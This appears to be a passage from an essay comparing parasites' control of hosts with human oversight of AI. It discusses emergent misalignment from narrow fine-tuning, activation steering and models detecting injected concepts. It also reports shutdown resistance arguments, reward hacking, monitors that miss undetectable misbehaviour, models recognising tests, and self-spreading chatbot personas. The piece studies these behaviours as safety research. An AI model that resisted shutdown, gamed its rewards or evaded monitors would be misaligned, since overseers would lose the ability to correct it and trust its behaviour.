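A very small change to a model's weights can alter its behaviour more widely than the training examples would suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discovery. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Comparable training without the flaws didn't have this effect. Later that year, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with one of the smallest changes that fine-tuning allows.

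That change was a rank-1 adapter. It leaves the original weights as they are and adds two trainable lists of numbers, a and b, at one place in the model. If x is the activity arriving there, the adapter adds

s(a·x)b

to the output. The number s is a fixed scale, and a·x is a single number that measures how far x points in the direction a. The adapter therefore works like a steering vector, b, whose strength depends on the input. Beside a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, the two lists would contain 10,000 numbers, compared with 25 million in the table.

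Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect by training a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. They then asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model judge the answers. Misaligned answers became much more common as soon as the training on risky advice began. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against further bad advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again. The broad shift is therefore real, but its size and how easily it reverses depend partly on features of the data, such as answer length, that are unrelated to the quality of the advice.

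The misbehavior probably extends beyond money because the model already represents many kinds of bad answer in overlapping ways, so the easiest way to learn one kind makes the others more likely too. An adapter this small may also be unable to learn to misbehave only when the subject is money, but that can't be the main reason, because Rao and colleagues saw similar results with a much larger adapter spread throughout the model.

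Two other results support this explanation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' activity before and after narrow training. The changes on the training questions overlapped moderately to strongly with those on unrelated test questions, though the misalignment affected some questions much more than others. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a steering vector built from a narrow task can also shift behaviour broadly, without any lasting change to the weights.

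A control point in a model may be powerful because many behaviours depend on it, but this may also make it hard to use selectively. The same is true of an insect's daily clock and the cockroach's central complex. In a model, researchers can compare the vectors for different behaviours in advance, but their similarity only weakly predicts how steering one behaviour will affect another. Raj steered one behaviour while measuring another in 1,176 tests, and found a correlation of only 0.29 between the similarity of the two vectors and the effect of steering one behaviour on the other.

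### Whether the model notices

Unlike an insect, a language model can answer questions about its own state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes experiments that Anthropic first reported in 2025. To make a vector for each of 50 random words, Lindsey recorded a model's activity when it was asked about that word and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activity, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

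A trial counted as a success only if the model's answer made sense, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept word, and correctly identified the concept. Requiring the report to come first excludes cases where the model could have worked out the answer by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported an injected thought.

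In most trials, the model failed to notice the injection. In one, Lindsey injected the vector for "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything and then wrote that the ocean was calm. Stronger injections could make the model write about the concept without noticing anything odd. When Lindsey left out the warning and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. A model that has not been warned about steering may therefore notice it far less often than the 20% figure suggests.

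An injected vector might just make a model more likely to answer "yes". Lindsey tested for this by asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no such tendency. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift towards "yes" completely explained the apparent detection in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Size may account for the difference. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that larger open models detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms, under several wordings of the question.

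The same study traced how detection works in one of those models. Some features respond to the disturbance and suppress others that normally produce the answer "no". The ability seems to come from training on people's preferences between answers. Before any such training, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

Existing tests may underestimate what models can detect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, training a single added vector raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts absent from the training.

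*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarises follow-up work in which models noticed that something had changed far more reliably than they could name the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which tested 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, is named for this difference between detecting a change and identifying it.

The models may sense only that something is unusual, rather than detect the injection itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the models' internal activity unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Models that had done well on the original test often reported these trials as injections. Given a choice between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, they couldn't reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections. Sensing that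 something is unusual could still be enough to make a steered model suspicious, but it would also make the model suspicious of strange prompts.

Detecting steering doesn't necessarily help a model resist it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect steering and found that detection and resistance were separate abilities.

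## Which features of parasite control carry over to AI oversight

A person overseeing a strong AI model, like a hairworm inside a cricket, can give only a few signals, while the model or the cricket does nearly all the work. But the worm's success depends on several conditions holding at once, and an overseer may have only some of them.

### One act or good conduct

A hairworm needs its cricket to enter water once. It doesn't matter how the cricket gets there or what else it does. People who give an AI model a month of programming work want much more: working code, honest accounts of what went wrong and no damage to other systems, including in situations they never thought of.

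"Narrow" means different things for parasites and for AI safety. A parasite's target is narrow because it covers very little of the host's behaviour, but it is often easy to hit, since a caterpillar can die on any of many high leaves. When AI safety researchers call their target narrow, they mean that few outcomes would be acceptable. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that the target is wider than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a more pessimistic writer on AI, believes. A superintelligent AI might, for example, gain power and then hand it to some person or institution, so its developers wouldn't have to specify a good future in detail. Byrnes concedes that this could end in permanent dictatorship, so the possibility widens the target mainly for people most concerned about extinction.

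Some aims are closer to a parasite's, such as getting a model to stop when told to. Stopping is a single act that the model can already perform, and an overseer can usually see whether it has happened. The overseer can also switch off the computers, an option no parasite has. Stopping is harder if the model has started other programs or passed its task to another model, because the overseer has to find and stop those too.

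Getting a model to report problems is less like a parasite's aim, because the model has to judge what counts as a problem. If it is told to report anything the overseer would want to know, that judgement is nearly as open-ended as good conduct.

A model might also have a reason to resist a shutdown, since it can't finish a task once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, finds the argument weak, noting that chess programs now far outplay grandmasters and are no harder to control. They aren't much of a test, though, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, and no move affects whether someone switches it off. The experiments with weak supervisors mostly trained models to judge answers, so it is still a guess that weak supervision would work better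 for stopping or reporting.

### Circuits that last, and models that don't

The jewel wasp's venom works on one cockroach after another because their nervous systems are nearly the same. AI models vary more, and developers replace them often. The best layer for steering differs between models, and a steering vector made for one model is generally useless in one with a different internal structure.

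The analogy is closer within a single model, since vectors from very early in pretraining could still steer the finished model. Developers can automatically repeat the search for vectors on each new model, whereas a parasite that meets an unfamiliar nervous system has only the method it inherited. For example, *Ophiocordyceps* killed a third species of carpenter ant but didn't make it bite.

Most language models learned from human writing, and Byrnes uses made-up figures to show how much this matters. In the example, an untrained model has a 1 in 10^50 chance of producing a certain difficult proof. The chance rises to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human ratings, and 30% after training on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining therefore multiplies the chance by 10^47, and all the later training multiplies it by 300. On this view, later training mostly selects among things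 the model can already do, much as a parasite selects among things its host can already do.

Byrnes warns that this may stop being true if developers rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. He expects future AI to acquire nearly all its behaviour that way, which would leave an overseer few human habits to bring out. He also expects such an AI to keep changing its own weights as it works, so its initial good intentions might not last. A control point could then move while the overseer was relying on it. Insects learn too, but a cockroach doesn't rebuild its walking circuits during the week the venom lasts.

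### Selection and testing

Parasites' methods evolved through natural selection, with an enormous number of failures along the way. A wasp can't return a cockroach to its state before the sting and try again. Developers can search much faster because they can copy a model exactly, try thousands of inputs from the same starting state, inspect the results and retrain the model.

But natural selection has an advantage over this kind of testing, because it acts on the outcome itself, the number of a parasite's surviving offspring. Developers have to score a model on something they can measure, so a model can score well by using tricks like those of Anthropic's nine agents. Byrnes argues that a reward based on observed behaviour can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught", and he expects capable future AIs to learn the second.

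Parasites also face hosts that evolve defences. Cockroaches defend themselves by kicking, and Del Giudice suspects brains contain many subtler defences against manipulation. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in a 2026 paper that AI systems that evolve could develop similar resistance, because any imperfect control would favour the systems best at evading it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, such systems could also pass on improvements acquired during use, without waiting for useful mutations.

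Boudry replies that people breed today's AI models much as farmers breed animals, selecting them to be helpful and obedient rather than leaving them to evolve in the wild. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that farmers selected for traits such as milk and fur, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, and people stay in control because they are more intelligent.

Boudry is right that it matters who does the selecting, but breeders can also select for evasion without meaning to. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 versions of a model misbehave, and a monitor catches 90 of them. Discarding those 90 cuts the share that misbehave from 10% to about 1% (10 of 910). But if the other ten escaped because the monitor can't detect what they do, running the monitor again will catch none of them. Developers who build the next generation from the surviving versions will pass on the kind of misbehaviour that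 their monitor misses.

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research that helps people direct an AI toward a goal probably also helps them make it more capable. Parasites don't have this problem, since hairworms can get better at controlling crickets without making the crickets more capable.

### How much failure each can afford

A parasite species can lose most of its members and still do well. An infected caterpillar, for example, releases millions of virus packages, and only a few have to reach another caterpillar.

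AI oversight is similar to parasite control when the mistakes are ordinary, because a user can reject a bad answer and the developer can train the model on the correction. The similarity doesn't hold when nobody can undo what the model has done, as in Byrnes's examples of an AI that copies itself out of its developers' reach or edits its own reward function.

Suppose an overseer blocks 99.9% of attempts at such an act, and the attempts are independent. The chance of blocking 1,000 attempts in a row is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A parasite that succeeded with 99.9% of its hosts would be very effective, but an overseer with the same success rate would probably fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. Real attempts may not be independent, because thousands of copies of one model share the same abilities. If one copy finds a way past the overseer, the others probably can too.

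Boudry worries less about partial failure. People have fought computer viruses for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, so he expects rogue AIs and the defences against them to keep adapting to each other. He makes an exception for an AI that improves itself too fast for anyone to respond, but considers this very implausible. The evidence from parasites is less reassuring for AI, because a parasite that kills off its only host species dies out too, while a sufficiently capable AI might not need people to survive.

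The consequences of a failure also depend on the level of control it affects. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. For example, a company that can't make one AI agent follow its instructions may still be able to shut down the project.

### Controlling a host that still has to work

Many parasites can ruin their host with little harm to themselves. *Ophiocordyceps* needs an ant to bite only once, so it loses nothing when the ant's jaw muscles waste away afterwards. Even ants that live for years with a tapeworm do hardly any work.

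An overseer wants a model that is still good at its work, but control often makes it worse, as steering did in Raj's tests. Developers who train a model on human ratings usually limit how far it can move from its pretrained state. Byrnes says that if they train it much harder, the model finds strange outputs that the reward model happens to score highly, which might be the same word repeated over and over. He thinks even the gentler training gives up a little capability to make models more cooperative.

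Cuckoos and similar birds are a closer match to AI oversight, since they need foster parents that can still find food. Nautilus' *The Wizards of Mind Control* reports that some of these birds use "mafia-like" strategies, retaliating when the foster parents reject the egg. Controlling hosts through retaliation leaves their abilities intact, but it works only if the parasite can tell what they have done.

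### A host that can reason about its controller

A cricket can't work out that it has a worm, but an AI model can read about oversight and may recognise a test. Chin and colleagues note that Meta's safety policy lists capabilities that could help an AI escape control, including awareness of evaluations and monitors and the ability to behave differently depending on whether a monitor is present. The experiments on injected concepts also show that some models can occasionally detect a change to their internal activity.

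How worrying this is depends on what a model does with the knowledge. Boudry thinks that most apparent deception by current models is a kind of storytelling. Models learned from human writing, so when they are given a scenario about a rogue AI, they continue the story. He adds that developers retrain models that deceive, so deception doesn't benefit them. But a model that can act on other computers could do real damage while continuing a story, and developers can retrain a model only for the deception they notice.

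Reasoning can also make oversight easier. A person can explain a rule's purpose to a model, and the model can flag unclear instructions or gaps in the overseer's checks. A parasite can't get such help from its host. This difference makes evidence from insects a poor guide to how a capable model would respond.

### Cues that stop working

Hairworms lead mantises onto asphalt because polarised light is no longer a reliable sign of water. Overseers also rely on cues, such as whether an answer looks correct or a program passes its tests, and these can also become unreliable when a model is given unfamiliar tasks. This is the closest parallel because it requires only a controller that responds to a sign of what it needs and surroundings in which that sign becomes unreliable.

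The problem is worse with AI because training can search for the places where a cue fails. A mantis comes across asphalt by accident, but a model rewarded for satisfying an imperfect measure has an incentive to find cases where the measure fails, and a more capable model is likely to find more of them. Byrnes mentions a program that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. He also argues that an inventive AI creates unfamiliar situations itself, by thinking of plans that its training didn't cover.

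Developers can correct such errors much faster than natural selection can, since they may be able to fix a faulty reward the same day they notice it. But they have to notice it first, and a program that has stopped playing Tetris is easier to spot than a persuasive wrong answer.

### What could ants ask of humans?

Even if an AI always obeyed its overseer, the overseer would have to know what to ask for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether people could give a superintelligent AI useful instructions, leaving aside whether it would follow them. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, as the ants understand it, and writes seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants in different ways.

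In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they end up breeding anteaters on vast farms and releasing them next to colonies to spear them. Some anteaters eat a lot of ants before the humans spear them. The ants have no concept of a farm, so they couldn't have forbidden this in advance and can't understand it afterwards.

In another, humans may study whatever they like but may act only in ways that ants can recognise. When a fungus starts to kill the ants, the humans identify it and lead infected ants away from their colonies. They aren't allowed to develop a drug against the fungus, because that is too far beyond what an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse.

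The two memoirs present a dilemma. To rule out something like the anteater farms, the ants would have to forbid humans from using methods that ants can't understand, but they would then lose most of the help that humans could give. The humans could instead try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. Conitzer doubts that this question has a meaningful answer, because ants that understood that much would no longer be the same kind of creature.

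Parasites avoid the dilemma because they only need their hosts to do things that already benefited the parasites' ancestors. *Ophiocordyceps* needs an ant to bite onto a plant, and natural selection fixed the kind of bite that works long ago. People, by contrast, would want a superintelligent AI largely for things they couldn't have specified themselves.

The ants may have a better option than these two memoirs suggest, though, which is to judge a drug by its results. An ant can't understand a drug, but it might be able to tell a thriving colony from a dying one, much as people judge medicines by whether patients recover. But this judgment comes only after the act, so it can't protect against irreversible harm.

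People also have language, and today's models learned many of their concepts from human writing, so the gap between people and these models is smaller than the gap between ants and people. Conitzer says his argument concerns only an AI that is as far above people as people are above ants. He suspects that many researchers who work on controlling AI have in mind a more modest system, such as one that is far faster than people or better at some kinds of science. Existing methods might work for such a system.

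### Small brain regions that steer a large one

Byrnes's account of the brain, explained in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, offers a rival example of a small controller steering a much larger system. In his account, the learning system, which includes the cortex, produces little that is useful at birth and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, changes much less during life. It produces innate reactions and the rewards that determine what the learning system learns. Byrnes estimates that the steering system makes up less than a tenth of the human brain.

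People feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a colleague, even though the steering system has no concept of a colleague. Byrnes explains this with circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering system, such as laughing or fleeing, from activity in the learning system. For example, an innate circuit that detects slight danger in a safe setting makes a baby laugh when tickled. The laughter assessor keeps its connections to the nerve cells that helped predict the laugh and weakens the rest. As the child learns more, the assessor starts to respond to jokes, which the innate circuit cannot recognise.

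The steering system thus uses concepts it doesn't have. Researchers do something loosely similar when they train a small classifier to read a larger model's internal activity, as Burns and colleagues did.

The steering system has two advantages over parasites as an example for AI oversight. It guides open-ended behaviour for a lifetime, including behaviour that evolution never encountered, while most parasites change one or two acts. It also shares an interest with the system it steers, since neither can reproduce without the other, so there is no reason for either to evolve defences against the other. Asterisk suggests that studying such circuits could turn Hinton's idea about mothers and babies into a research programme, though a speculative one.

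The evidence for the theory is incomplete. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell that send signals to different parts of a learning centre, which is consistent with many separate teaching signals. In mice, a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that evolution stored detailed instructions there, but it also suggests that the steering system is complex despite being small. Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

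The steering also fails fairly often. People use contraception and take drugs that suppress their appetite. Byrnes discusses psychopaths, who can understand what other people feel without caring. Attempts to teach them empathy have sometimes only made them better at faking it.

The shared interest is also hard to reproduce. An AI and its overseer don't succeed or fail together the way two parts of one body do, so developers would have to design the AI's motives. Byrnes thinks the human brain's rewards for compassion and following norms amount to dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows how to write them. Asterisk adds that his account may have little relevance to AI safety if language models can become generally intelligent without a brain-like design. Even a full understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

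Byrnes doesn't think his account supports using weaker AIs to supervise stronger ones. Suppose a strong AI has spent six months planning a new company. Each of its decisions depends on what it learned in that time, so a weaker AI checking one decision in a thousand might have to redo most of the project. If the weaker AI learned the same new ideas, its own motives might change too, and people would have less reason to trust it. This objection is serious for long projects with no clear test of success, but it matters much less for work such as a formal proof, which a simple program can check however the AI found it.

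### AI personas as the parasites

Some writers reverse the comparison and treat AI personas as parasites and people as their hosts. Their main example is the chatbot characters known as spiral personas, which attracted attention in 2025 and appeared mostly in conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. These characters encouraged users to spread text that could bring out similar characters in other conversations. In this comparison, the parasite is more precisely the pattern of text that spreads, and the persona is only a symptom. A persona could therefore seem kind and still belong to a pattern that harms users as it spreads.

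If the comparison holds, patterns that spread by different routes should become increasingly different from one another, which people can check. But natural selection probably has little to do with these personas, since models get most of their behaviour from training. Boudry raises a related objection to the claim that AI products are "selfish" because they hold people's attention. He compares it to saying that poodles' genes manipulate people's liking for cute animals, when people chose the poodles. A few observers also think the personas have become less common, and some of them connect this with the withdrawal of GPT-4o. If they are right, the personas may have depended more on the behaviour of one model than on an ability to spread.

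### Whether to draw any lesson at all

Parasites succeed partly because the host itself counteracts most disturbances. An AI model may do the same, which is the best argument for learning from parasites. If this explanation is right, weak oversight should work best when the model already has the necessary ability and many different outcomes would be acceptable. The experiments with weak supervisors fit this only partly. Student models did well on language tasks, which pretraining had prepared them for, but poorly at predicting which answers people prefer, although their pretraining data presumably included a lot about human preferences too.

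The first argument against applying parasite control to AI oversight is that the examples are all successes. Biologists study parasites whose methods worked, because lineages that depended on controlling their hosts and failed have died out. The surviving parasites show that such control is possible, but they are little evidence of how often a new attempt succeeds, and overseeing a new kind of AI is a new attempt. The hosts in the best-understood cases also couldn't reason about what was happening to them, which is the ability that makes a very capable AI hard to oversee.

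Researchers can also experiment on AI models directly. For existing models, it seems that evidence from parasites adds little when it agrees with those experiments and should count for less when it doesn't. Nobody can yet experiment on an AI far more intelligent than people, so researchers have to rely more on comparisons there, but such an AI would also be much less like a cricket than today's models are.
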